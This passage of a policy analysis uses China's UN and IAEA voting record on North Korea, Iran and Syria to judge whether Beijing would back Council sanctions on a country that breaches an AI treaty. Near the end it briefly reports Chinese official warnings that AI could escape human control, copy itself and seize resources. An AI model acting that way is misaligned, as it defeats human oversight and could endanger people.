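The Council vote in the last row concerned the experts who monitored sanctions on Iran, and not the Board's report itself.

### North Korea's report and North Korea's bomb

In April 1993, China and Libya were the only Board members to vote against reporting North Korea to the Council for refusing to let inspectors into two suspected nuclear waste sites. China abstained in the Council the following month, which allowed the other members to urge North Korea to admit the inspectors and stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but they imposed no penalty.

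The second report, on 12 February 2003, concerned a much more open breach. North Korea had cut the agency's seals, expelled its inspectors and announced that it was leaving the treaty. Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on North Korea, February 12* (2003) records 31 votes in favour and none against, with Cuba and Russia abstaining. The other two of the Board's 35 members did not vote. China was on the Board and did not abstain, so it very probably voted in favour, though it could have been one of those two.

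China was less cooperative in New York. American officials wanted a formal Council statement condemning North Korea, but China and Russia opposed one because they feared it would escalate the crisis, RFE/RL (2003) reported. On 8 April, China stalled the statement, arguing that it would "complicate" diplomacy, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT*. The Council discussed the case behind closed doors the next day, eight weeks after the Board's vote. The Mexican ambassador, the Council's president for April, later wrote that members "had expressed their concern" and would keep monitoring the matter (Aguilar Zinser, 2003, *Letter dated 28 July 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Mexico*). As an alternative to Council action, China hosted talks between North Korea and the United States later in April, and six-country talks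 from August.

The Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in October 2006, five days after the country tested a nuclear device and more than three and a half years after the 2003 report. China voted for them and for nine more rounds by the end of 2017. Each round followed a nuclear test or a rocket or missile launch rather than a new report from the agency. China accepted the inspectors' finding in 2003 but was not willing to punish North Korea until it tested a bomb about 100 kilometres from the Chinese border.

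### Iran and the fifteen months to a first sanction

The Iranian case began similarly, but the Council acted without waiting for Iran to build a bomb. Iran had hidden enrichment and other nuclear work from the agency for years. When the Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005, China was among the twelve members that abstained, according to leaked accounts of the vote collected by the Acronym Institute. The Board put off reporting Iran to the Council.

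Iran resumed enrichment research in January 2006. On 4 February the Board voted to report it to the Council, and Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006) lists both China and Russia in favour. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* considered their votes significant because both had abstained in September and both had vetoes on the Council. In return for their votes, the Council would not take up the matter until March, which gave Iran another month to negotiate. Russia had demanded the delay and China seconded it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Panel Puts Iran on Notice*, which also noted that both countries had major trade with Iran.

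China then voted for all six resolutions that the Council adopted on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010. The first, resolution 1696 of July 2006, demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. The Council imposed sanctions in December 2006 with resolution 1737 and tightened them in 2007, 2008 and 2010. The last resolution, 1929, restricted sales of heavy weapons to Iran, banned work on missiles able to carry nuclear warheads, and created a panel of experts to monitor compliance. Brazil and Turkey, elected members that had just negotiated a nuclear fuel deal with Iran, voted against it, and Lebanon abstained. China voted for it even though it had a veto and more business interests in Iran than Brazil or Turkey.

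Iran is the best precedent for the hopeful reading. A finding by inspectors led to binding sanctions on Iran, and China voted for them even though Iran sold it oil. However, the first sanctions came fifteen months after the finding. Iran could not have built an enrichment industry in that time, but X could finish training its model. A ban on new chips would then punish X for that training run and might hinder the next one.

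China may also have feared what would happen without sanctions. *The Washington Post* reported in November 2009 that two White House officials had travelled to Beijing and warned that Israel might bomb Iran, which could disrupt China's oil supply. China voted for another critical Board resolution that month. China could reason the same way if other governments were seriously considering an attack on X's data centre.

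### A reactor that no longer existed

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert. The IAEA later concluded that the building had very probably been a nuclear reactor, which Syria should have declared. On 9 June 2011 the Board voted 17 to six to find Syria in noncompliance and report it to the Council. Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela voted against, and eleven members abstained. The 17 votes in favour came from fewer than half of the Board's members, but they were enough because abstentions are not counted when calculating the majority.

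Russia and China told the other governors that they saw no reason to involve the Council, according to Solar Daily's *IAEA reports Syria to UN over nuke allegations* (2011). They argued, in part, that the Council deals with international peace and security, while the site at Dair Alzour no longer existed. This has some legal basis, since Article 39 requires a threat and a destroyed site is hard to describe as one. X's government could make a similar argument by stopping its training run as soon as inspectors discovered it and then claiming that the breach was over. The comparison fails if X kept the trained model, because the model would be the dangerous part.

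The Carnegie Endowment (2011) correctly predicted that the Council would not act, because Russia and China had voted no in Vienna. The Council heard a closed briefing in July, but no government put a draft resolution to a vote. China and Russia had in effect blocked action without casting a veto. A hostile vote on the agency's board may well be enough to end an AI case too, if other governments expect it to be repeated in the Council.

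### What China took out of the drafts

China usually negotiated a weaker text before voting for a sanctions resolution. On 6 September 2017, for example, after North Korea's sixth and largest nuclear test, the United States circulated a severe draft. Five days later, after talks with China and Russia, the Council unanimously adopted a milder version as resolution 2375.

| Subject | American draft | Resolution 2375 |
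|---|---|---|
| Crude oil sales to North Korea | Banned | Held at the level of the previous twelve months |
| Refined oil sales | Banned | Limited to 2 million barrels a year from 2018 |
| Kim Jong Un | Assets frozen, travel banned | No measures |
| Stopping suspect ships on the high seas | States may use "all necessary measures" | Inspection only if the ship's flag state consents |
| North Korean textile exports | Banned | Banned |

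The resolution still required a substantial cut. By American estimates, North Korea had been importing about 4.5 million barrels of refined oil a year, and the new limit was roughly 55 per cent lower. In December, after North Korea launched an intercontinental missile, China voted to lower the limit to 500,000 barrels, almost 90 per cent below the original import level.

China's changes protected North Korea's government from collapse and ruled out any use of force, but North Korean exporters still lost most of their lawful foreign trade. If China followed the same approach with X, it would probably try to replace a complete ban on chips with a limit on quantity, remove X's leaders from the list of sanctions targets, and require consent for searches of ships or data centres. The Council might then adopt sanctions that hurt X but left it able to train large models.

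### Customs officers and middlemen

A vote for sanctions matters less if the government casting it does little to apply them. Noland (2009), in *The (Non-)Impact of UN Sanctions on North Korea*, found that the 2006 sanctions had no perceptible effect on North Korea's trade with its two largest partners, China and South Korea. This was partly because the Council banned sales of luxury goods but let each state decide what counted as a luxury.

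Later sanctions had more effect, though not always the intended one. In *Stopping North Korea, Inc.* (2016), Park and Walsh described how North Korean buyers responded by moving their work into China and paying higher fees to more capable Chinese middlemen, which improved some of their procurement.

China's recorded imports from North Korea fell by nearly 90 per cent in 2018, after the heavy sanctions of the previous year. This suggests that Beijing can enforce sanctions strictly when it wants to. It did not keep up the effort for long. UN experts found that in 2019 North Korean ships were transferring large amounts of banned coal to Chinese barges.

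Garver (2011) argued in *Is China Playing a Dual Game in Iran?* that Beijing cooperated with Washington enough to protect their relationship while strengthening its ties with Tehran and limiting the damage from sanctions. But some of what Western officials complained about was lawful. The Council never banned purchases of Iranian oil, so China could buy it without breaking a resolution it had voted for.

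Advanced chips would be harder to police than coal. A smuggler can carry several hundred thousand dollars' worth in a suitcase, and a company in X could rent computing power in another country without importing any chips. If China abstained on the ban, other governments would still need evidence that Chinese customs officers and data centre companies were applying it.

### No new sanctions since 2017

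China has not voted for new nuclear sanctions on any country since December 2017. In 2019 and 2021 it joined Russia in proposing to lift some of the sanctions on North Korea, but neither proposal succeeded.

On 26 May 2022, after North Korea had resumed intercontinental missile tests, China and Russia vetoed an American draft that would have cut the limit on refined oil from 500,000 to 375,000 barrels a year and the limit on crude from 4 million to 3 million. The other thirteen members voted in favour. In 2017 China had supported resolution 2397, which imposed a similar penalty for a similar offence. In that resolution the Council also decided that it "will take action" to restrict oil further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile, so China had in effect promised to support a measure like the one it vetoed.

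China's ambassador argued in 2022 that more sanctions would not solve the problem and would hurt ordinary North Koreans. He also blamed Washington for offering North Korea nothing in return for suspending tests in 2018. These were serious policy arguments, but China could have made the one about sanctions before it voted for resolution 2397.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions on North Korea. Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, pointed out that the panel had documented Russia's violations, which gave Moscow a direct reason to end its work. China abstained and left the veto to Russia, as it often does.

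China's votes on Iran changed first on the IAEA Board. It supported a critical resolution in September 2012, voted against the next one in June 2020, and has opposed every one since. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* recorded that China and Russia cast the only no votes in June 2024. In June 2025, when the Board found Iran in noncompliance for the first time since 2005, Burkina Faso also voted no. Niger joined China and Russia in voting no that November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, and again in June 2026, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board demands Iran report uranium stocks, grant inspectors access to facilities*.

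On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran to the Council for the first time in 20 years. It did so mainly because Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Support for action grew from 19 votes in 2025 to 23, but China, Russia and Niger still voted no.

The next day, China and Russia opposed an attempt to reactivate the Council's committee on Iran sanctions, Massoud (2026) reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*. On 17 September they vetoed a one-year extension for the committee's panel of experts, while Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Euronews' *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions* (2026). The Council had created the panel with resolution 1929, which China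 voted for in 2010. Fu Cong said China opposed using the Council to force the restoration of sanctions, and that the priority was to stop the fighting and return to talks, according to Ifeng's *就涉伊朗制裁委员会专家小组授权延期决议草案* (2026).

That veto does not clearly show how China responds to an inspectors' report, because China and Russia deny that the UN sanctions on Iran came back into force. The Council discussed the report itself in October despite both countries' objections, according to Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026).

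China does not shield Iran from all criticism in the Council. In March 2026, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817 (2026)* condemned Iran's attacks on Jordan and six Gulf states. It passed with thirteen votes in favour, none against and two abstentions. China could have vetoed the resolution but chose not to. However, the resolution imposed no sanctions, and the states attacked included some of China's main oil suppliers.

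### Why the votes changed

China's voting record does not suggest that it simply protects its friends. It voted for ten rounds of sanctions on North Korea, its only formal treaty ally, and for sanctions on Iran, which was already an important trading partner. It opposed even reporting Syria to the Council, though Syria mattered much less to its economy than Iran did.

China's relations with the accused governments still explain part of its voting record. The Council adopted its harshest sanctions on North Korea while relations between Beijing and Pyongyang were cold, before Xi Jinping first met Kim Jong Un in March 2018. China has also drawn closer to Iran, signing a 25-year cooperation agreement with it in 2021 and welcoming it into BRICS in 2024. Nobody can test the shield argument's prediction about a government that China disliked, because the Board has never reported one to the Council.

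Relations with Washington fit the timing better. All of China's votes for nuclear sanctions came between 2006 and 2017, when it still had much to gain from cooperating with the United States. In 2018 Washington imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods, and it later restricted China's access to advanced chips. Iran International similarly noted that Moscow and Beijing had grown closer to Tehran as their relations with Washington worsened. But this does not explain why China opposed reporting Syria to the Council in 2011. NATO's bombing of Libya, which had begun less than three months earlier, is a more likely influence.

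Another possible explanation for the timing is that the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. China could reasonably conclude that Iran had been punished after complying with the deal, and that the United States was largely to blame for what Iran did later. This helps to explain China's votes on Iran but not its veto on North Korea, where there was no such deal.

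China had been voting against resolutions on Iran for five years when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. It voted against the noncompliance finding on 12 June, the day before Israel's first strikes. The bombing therefore explains less of China's opposition than Chinese officials might claim, though it gave Iran an argument that safe inspections had become impossible and probably made China more determined to oppose Western drafts.

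China also has real doubts about sanctions, which it has voiced for decades. These doubts fit its 2022 veto fairly well, since ten rounds of sanctions had not stopped North Korea from building more weapons. But they cannot explain its Board votes of November 2025 and June 2026. In those resolutions the Board asked Iran to account for its uranium and let inspectors in, and imposed no sanctions, so a government that disliked sanctions but trusted inspectors could have voted yes.

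China's rivalry with Washington therefore seems to be the best single explanation, though the identity of the accused also seems to affect how far China is willing to go. This is evidence against the idea that a clear finding by inspectors would settle China's vote on X. The findings against Iran in 2005 and 2025 had a similar legal basis, but China abstained on the first and opposed the second.

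The record also fits poorly with the third reading, that China would avoid being isolated from developing countries. In 2022 all ten elected members of the Council, including Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, India, Kenya and Mexico, voted for the sanctions on North Korea, but China vetoed the draft. In September 2026, eight of the ten elected members supported the Iran panel, and China vetoed that too. China's wish for good relations with these governments was evidently not strong enough to change its vote when it had already sided against Washington.

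### From reactors to data centres

Neither China nor any other permanent member has been the accused in any of these cases. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which of its civilian sites to offer for inspection, so the agency would have little opportunity to find it in breach. The nuclear record is therefore some guide to how China would treat Country X if X were a smaller state, but not to how it would respond to a report on one of its own laboratories.

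China's sixteen votes for resolutions on North Korea and Iran are weaker evidence than their number suggests of how it would vote, even in a case against a smaller state. They concern only two countries and date from a period of better relations with the United States. China's recent votes are a better guide to the present, but almost all concern the same two countries.

China's interests would also differ. Nuclear weapons in North Korea could lead Japan and South Korea to build their own, so China had strong reasons to want the rules enforced, whatever it thought of Washington. Whether it has a comparable reason to fear X's training run depends on how dangerous Chinese leaders think advanced AI is. If the run alarmed them enough, China might respond as it did to North Korea's first bomb.

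The most useful part of the precedent may be the difference between a reported violation and a nuclear test. Seismic stations around the world recorded North Korea's tests, so nobody had to trust an American intelligence report or an inspector's judgement to know they had happened. A training run produces no such signal. The evidence that it had breached a limit would be chip counts, electricity records and disputed estimates, closer to the uranium traces in Iran than to an explosion. China could easily ask for more investigation, as it has done before. The equivalent of a test might be an accident, or a cyberattack traceable to X's model, and a chip ban would then be too late to prevent the harm.

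Anyone drafting an AI treaty can also learn from the Board's voting rule. Al-Monitor reported that after the September 2026 vote, Iran's mission complained that the Board had adopted the resolution "nonconsensually". China might want a consensus rule for an AI agency too. Of the five reports to the Council in the table, only the 2003 report on North Korea had no votes against it. If the IAEA had needed consensus, the other four would have failed in Vienna, and China would not have had to decide how to vote on the sanctions against Iran.

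## China's response to the return of UN sanctions on Iran

China once voted for a procedure that could restore sanctions even if China objected. On 20 July 2015 the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal Iran had just reached with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, and the Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. The resolution also contained the snapback procedure for restoring them, which three European governments used in August 2025. China's reaction is the closest available test of whether it would accept AI penalties it could not block.

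### How snapback reverses the veto

Western governments feared in 2015 that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto new sanctions, so the resolution puts the opposite question to the Council:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council that it believes another participant is in "significant non-performance" of its commitments.
2. This starts a 30-day clock. Any Council member can submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and if nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
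3. The Council votes on the draft, which any permanent member can veto.
4. If the Council has not adopted the draft when the 30 days run out, the old sanctions apply again.

France or the United Kingdom could therefore bring the sanctions back alone, even if the other fourteen members wanted to keep them lifted. China could not use its veto to prevent this, because a veto could only defeat the draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, which China wanted to pass.

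China accepted this procedure within limits. It applied only to Iran and was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Restored sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts companies had already signed with Iran, which protected Chinese investors. The deal also had its own dispute procedure, which began in a Joint Commission of the participants and lasted about five weeks.

The United States first tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, by notifying the Council of Iran's non-performance. Thirteen of the fifteen members, including China, France and the United Kingdom, disputed the United States' right to do so. The Secretary-General did not act on the notification, and the UN did not restore its sanctions.

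### The votes of September 2025

China opposed the second attempt to invoke snapback before it began. On 15 August 2025, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that invoking it would not help the parties build trust or return to talks (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Remarks on August 15, 2025*, 2025).

On 28 August, France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) began the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran. In their letter to the Council's president, the E3 (2025) cited "clear factual evidence" of significant non-performance by Iran. China and Russia responded with a draft resolution that would have extended resolution 2231 by six months, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). The E3 had offered a similar delay, but only if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

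No member submitted the draft that the procedure required, so South Korea, the Council's president for September, introduced one on 8 September, according to Security Council Report (2025). When the Council voted on 19 September, the United Nations recorded four votes in favour, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, nine against, and abstentions from Guyana and South Korea. A week later, China and Russia's proposal for a six-month delay also received only four votes in favour.

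The reversed veto did not affect the outcome in 2025, because the draft of 19 September received only four of the nine votes it needed. China could not complain that one Western government had overridden the rest of the Council, since Panama, Sierra Leone and Somalia had also voted against the draft.

The sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September, which was midnight GMT on 28 September (Reuters, *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails*, 2025), so governments use both dates. The UN Secretariat put the sanctions list and the sanctions committee's website back online. The European Union, Japan and Turkey reimposed the measures within days. Turkey generally applies UN sanctions but not American or European ones.

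China did not accept that the sanctions had returned. On 18 October, its ambassador, Fu Cong, signed a joint letter with the Iranian and Russian missions declaring that resolution 2231 had ended, and with it the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025, *Letter dated 18 October 2025*).

### China's legal argument and Europe's

China made its fullest legal argument nine days before the European notification, in Fu (2025), *Letter dated 19 August 2025 from the Permanent Representative of China*. Fu argued that the Council, by endorsing the deal, had made it an inseparable and binding part of resolution 2231, so a government could not use the resolution without following the deal's terms. Those terms required it to exhaust the dispute procedure first, starting in the Joint Commission. But according to Fu, the Commission had been unable to work effectively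 since the American withdrawal in 2018 and had never decided to activate the procedure. Fu concluded that any attempt to skip the procedure would be "void".

Fu's second argument was that the United States had broken the deal first. After Washington left and restored its own sanctions, Iran lost the economic benefits it had been promised and was "forced" to reduce its compliance. Fu argued that reimposing UN sanctions without addressing the American breach would be a unilateral punishment of Iran.

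On 28 August the foreign ministers of China, Iran and Russia extended this argument to the Europeans. Their *Joint letter by the foreign ministers of Iran China and Russia* (Iran's Foreign Ministry, 2025) argues that the E3 had committed material breaches of their own and so could not claim rights under the deal. The International Court of Justice stated a similar principle in its 1971 opinion on Namibia. The accusation had some basis, since in October 2023 the E3 kept missile-related sanctions that the deal required them to lift. The ministers concluded that the notification was null and void and that no action based on it could bind UN members.

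The European governments base their argument on paragraph 11 of the resolution, which requires a notification from a participant that "believes" there is significant non-performance. All three were still participants, unlike the United States in 2020. They also say they started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and spent years trying to reach a settlement. At a Council meeting in July 2026, Britain pointed to more than 60 IAEA reports on Iran's nuclear escalation in six years, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. France added that Iran had accumulated over 400 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten nuclear devices. The deal had allowed 300 kilograms enriched to 3.67 per cent.

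France also rejected the claim that the resolution had expired, arguing that snapback had prolonged it. Paragraph 9 supports France, because it cancels the October 2025 expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. China's argument about expiry therefore depends entirely on its argument that the notification was invalid, since a valid notification would have restored the sanctions and prevented the expiry.

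No court has ruled on the dispute, but the Europeans seem to have the stronger case on the text. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the deal's dispute procedure, although the deal itself expects a complaining state to describe its good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure. Fu's reading also sets a condition that nobody could have met, since he himself says the Joint Commission could not work. Because the Commission takes most decisions by consensus, requiring it to activate the procedure would have let Iran or China block snapback. China's complaint about the United States is politically fair, but snapback under paragraph 11 does not depend on who broke the deal first.

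### A committee without experts

Although China could not prevent the sanctions from returning, it could obstruct the Council's administration of them. The 1737 Committee, named after the resolution that created it in 2006, administers the sanctions and includes all fifteen Council members. It maintains the list of sanctioned people and companies, considers requests for exemptions and reports to the Council every 90 days. A panel of experts is supposed to investigate violations for it. The committee decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision, even one without a veto in the Council.

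On 23 December 2025, the Council met on the subject for the first time since snapback, and members argued over whether they were entitled to meet at all, according to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025). The United States held the Council's presidency in March 2026 and included a briefing on the committee's work in the monthly programme. China and Russia refused to approve the programme, according to Security Council Report's *Security Council Plan of Work for March 2026* (2026), so the United States circulated an informal plan instead.

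The dispute then spread beyond Iran. According to Security Council Report (2026), the Council could not agree on chairs for any of its subsidiary bodies in 2026 because China and Russia denied that the committee existed. The United States took on the functions of committee chair for the month and drafted a report, but China and Russia objected, and the meeting went ahead without the report.

Colombia tried again as president in June, with much the same result. By then, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee had held no meetings in over eight months. It had received 13 requests to exempt assets from the freeze and had objected to none. Each time, China and Russia apparently wrote to repeat that they did not recognise the committee or consider themselves bound by the sanctions. The committee had not approved an American update to the sanctions list or the eight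 experts whom Rosemary DiCarlo, the UN's political affairs chief, had proposed for the panel.

The exemption requests show that at least some governments were treating the sanctions as law, since no one would need an exemption from a freeze that wasn't being applied. China and Russia seem to have let these requests through after putting their objection in writing.

At the meeting on 9 June, China's representative said that the Council "has never reached a consensus" on snapback, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. This is true but irrelevant, because the procedure was designed to work without consensus. Liberia proposed that the Secretary-General's staff temporarily take over the reporting. A month later, China told the Council that the Secretary-General should stop reporting on resolution 2231 altogether.

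The panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Nichols (2026) reported in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the panel had formally existed for a year without members, because appointments also need consensus. When China and Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, Fu argued that the American draft would undermine the Council's "unity and credibility", according to China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026).

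The table shows how the Council voted at each stage.

| Date | Question | Vote (for–against–abstaining) | Does the veto apply? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2025 | Keep the sanctions lifted | 4–9–2 | Yes | Failed, so the sanctions were due to return |
| 26 September 2025 | Delay their return by six months | 4–9–2 | Yes | Failed |
| March 2026 | Discuss the committee's work | 11–2–2 | No | Meeting held |
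| 9 June 2026 | Discuss the committee's work | 11–2–2 | No | Meeting held |
| July 2026 | Discuss resolution 2231 | 11–2–2 | No | Meeting held |
| 17 September 2026 | Extend the expert panel | 11–2–2 | Yes | Vetoed |

In all four votes of 2026, China and Russia voted against, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and the other eleven members voted in favour. Those eleven could hold as many meetings as they liked, because votes on the agenda are procedural and cannot be vetoed, but they could not keep the panel.

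The veto had little immediate effect because the panel had no members. But the panel's mandate has now lapsed, and reviving it would take a new resolution. The sanctions have no expiry date, and France, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto any attempt to lift them. In early December 2026, the Secretariat and most Council members considered the sanctions still in force, but two permanent members denied that they existed, and no UN experts were monitoring compliance.

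### China's trade with Iran

There is little sign that the return of the sanctions changed China's trade with Iran. The UN sanctions do not cover purchases of Iranian oil, which make up most of that trade. The shipping-data company Kpler estimates that China bought about 1.4 million barrels of Iranian oil a day in 2025. China went on buying after September. Chinese customs figures record no Iranian crude, much of which arrives labelled as Malaysian.

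A better test of China's compliance is its trade in the goods that the resolutions restrict, which are nuclear and missile technology and heavy weapons. In October 2025 CNN reported, citing European intelligence sources, that 2,000 tonnes of sodium perchlorate had arrived in Iran from Chinese suppliers since 29 September. Manufacturers can turn this chemical into the main ingredient of solid missile fuel. The UN list includes that ingredient but not sodium perchlorate, so it is debatable whether the shipments broke the sanctions. China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case and that China controlled such exports in line with its obligations. A UN panel of experts would normally have investigated the shipments, but none was operating.

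Trade figures for 2026 cannot settle the matter either, because the war that began in February, Iran's effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz and the American blockade of Iranian ports would have disrupted trade with or without UN sanctions. In June the American representative accused China and Russia of distracting attention from "their own non-compliance". China maintains that it has nothing to comply with, which at least suggests that it has not told its companies or customs officers to apply the restored measures.

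### The method or the principle

China may have objected only to how the Europeans used snapback, not to automatic measures in general. It voted for the procedure in 2015, and in his note of August 2025 Fu treated it as valid law with conditions attached. The draft that China and Russia put to a vote on 26 September would have extended resolution 2231 until April 2026, presumably with its snapback clause intact, so the Europeans could have tried again. China would hardly have sponsored that draft if it rejected automatic penalties in principle. The American withdrawal from the deal also gave China an unusually good excuse to object in this case.

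However, some of China's objections were to snapback itself rather than to the method. Lin Jian opposed its use almost two weeks before the Europeans sent their letter because he said it would harm diplomacy, and Fu made the same argument at length in his note. That objection would apply to almost any use of the procedure, since a government facing renewed sanctions can usually threaten to leave the talks. China also did not describe a workable way for the Europeans to trigger snapback correctly. After the sanctions returned, it could have recorded its legal protest and let the experts start work, much as it did with the exemption requests, but it blocked the experts.

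China's conduct therefore gives moderate support to the shield argument. It accepted a measure it could not block when the measure was unlikely to be used, targeted another country and was part of a deal China wanted. When the measure was used against a partner, China refused to recognise the result. It might respond differently if Country X broke an AI treaty that every other member had kept, because China could not blame the breach on Washington and would need another reason to reject the penalty.

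### What an AI treaty could copy

Negotiators could write a similar procedure for AI. When the treaty took effect, the Council would adopt a resolution banning chip sales to any party that the treaty's agency found in breach. The ban on X would begin 30 days after the agency reported its breach, unless the Council voted to stop it. China could not veto the ban at that point, but the original resolution would need its acceptance. Getting that would be harder than in 2015, when the Council was providing for the return of sanctions it had already imposed on a particular country. For AI, the Council would have to approve penalties without knowing who would suffer them. Thirty days might also be long enough for X to finish its training run.

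If the deadline passed, most governments would probably apply the ban, as the European Union, Japan and Turkey did with Iran. This would achieve more than a vetoed resolution, especially with countries that recognise only UN sanctions. But China could still claim that the agency's report was invalid, block the committee and its experts, and let Chinese companies keep selling to X.

Better drafting could remove some of these obstacles. The treaty could make a majority finding by the agency's board the only condition for starting the clock, so that nobody could later object that talks were unfinished or that a commission had never met. It could also assign monitoring to the agency's own inspectors, whose appointment and budget would not depend on the Council. If the Council did create a panel of experts, its mandate should last as long as the sanctions. China and Russia took advantage of the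 fact that the Iran panel needed regular renewal while the sanctions did not.

National compliance is harder to fix, because no clause can make Chinese customs officers stop a shipment if Beijing denies that the ban exists.

After the return of UN sanctions on Iran, China's negotiators may be less willing to agree to a reversed veto again. They might instead ask that a joint commission of the members approve every complaint by consensus before the countdown can start, which would restore China's veto at an earlier stage.

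## Whether Beijing and Washington see advanced AI as a threat that warrants Council action

The Council would have to find a threat to the peace before ordering any penalties, even through a reversed veto, and China or the United States could block that finding. A chip ban on Country X therefore depends on both governments accepting, or at least not denying, that one country's training run can endanger others.

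The Council has made such findings about dangers other than war. In September 2014 it unanimously declared the Ebola outbreak in Africa a threat to international peace and security. When Covid-19 spread, China and the United States argued over whether a resolution should mention the World Health Organization (WHO), and the Council adopted no resolution on the pandemic until 1 July 2020, more than three months after the WHO declared it. Washington blamed Beijing for Covid-19, while nobody blamed a permanent member for Ebola. A case against X would also begin with an accusation, so Covid-19 is probably the better guide to how the Council would respond.

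### Loss of control in China's official texts

Chinese regulators have written about AI escaping human control for more than two years. In September 2024 they published a safety framework under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It described future systems that might obtain resources, copy themselves and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A year later the drafters added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website linked that principle to human survival. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a framework that also warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

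The most alarming text is an essay on the challenges of governing AI worldwide, published on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid rise in AI's abilities, systems could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. It did not call for slower development. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language the strongest on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautioned that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view and not a change of policy.

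Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was also speeding up research into broader AI legislation. On 3 November the economic planning agency promised to accelerate that legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported. Guidelines from May already require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by AI agents, which act with much less supervision than chatbots.

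This evidence suggests that Beijing takes loss of control seriously. But the frameworks and guidelines are addressed to developers in China. Beijing can worry about its own companies' models and regulate those companies without deciding that a foreign training run threatens the peace.

### What regulators and laboratories work on

In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written for the Asia Society, an American organisation, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) gave somewhat different accounts of the July conference in Shanghai. Alvin Wang Graylin found that regulators were still focused mainly on information security and on keeping AI output within state content rules. Laboratories generally treated safety as compliance with those rules, and few prioritised loss of control. Graylin concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain support, and that joint work against the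 misuse of AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks might be more viable.

Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, saw thinking change quickly. Xi Jinping said there that AI should "always remain under human control". Triolo called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking, and a leading safety researcher joked that they "could have been written by me". Triolo also described a growing network of Chinese laboratories, institutes and standards bodies that evaluate advanced models. However, there was little public evidence that the most technically capable of them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, could legally demand early access to models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. If China has not given its own evaluators that right, it is presumably some way from giving it to foreign inspectors.

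Both accounts can be true if China's leaders and research institutes are alarmed but the officials who apply the rules are not yet. Both describe a conference held four months before the *Qiushi* essay, so Graylin's judgement may be a little out of date.

Chinese companies seem less worried. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs, who had the impression that the industry takes human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. Officials who shared that outlook might see X's training run as a competitor's project rather than an emergency. They may also distrust the people raising the alarm. According to Thorbecke, Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back.

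If Graylin is right about what is viable, China would accept a Council resolution on terrorists' misuse of AI much more readily than a finding that a government's own training run threatens the peace.

### Fear of each other's models

Each government already describes some of the other's AI as dangerous. In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, The Straits Times reported. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither proposed taking the matter to the Council, where the other's government has a veto. Chen wanted stronger AI security in China, and Bessent wanted American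 laboratories to keep their lead.

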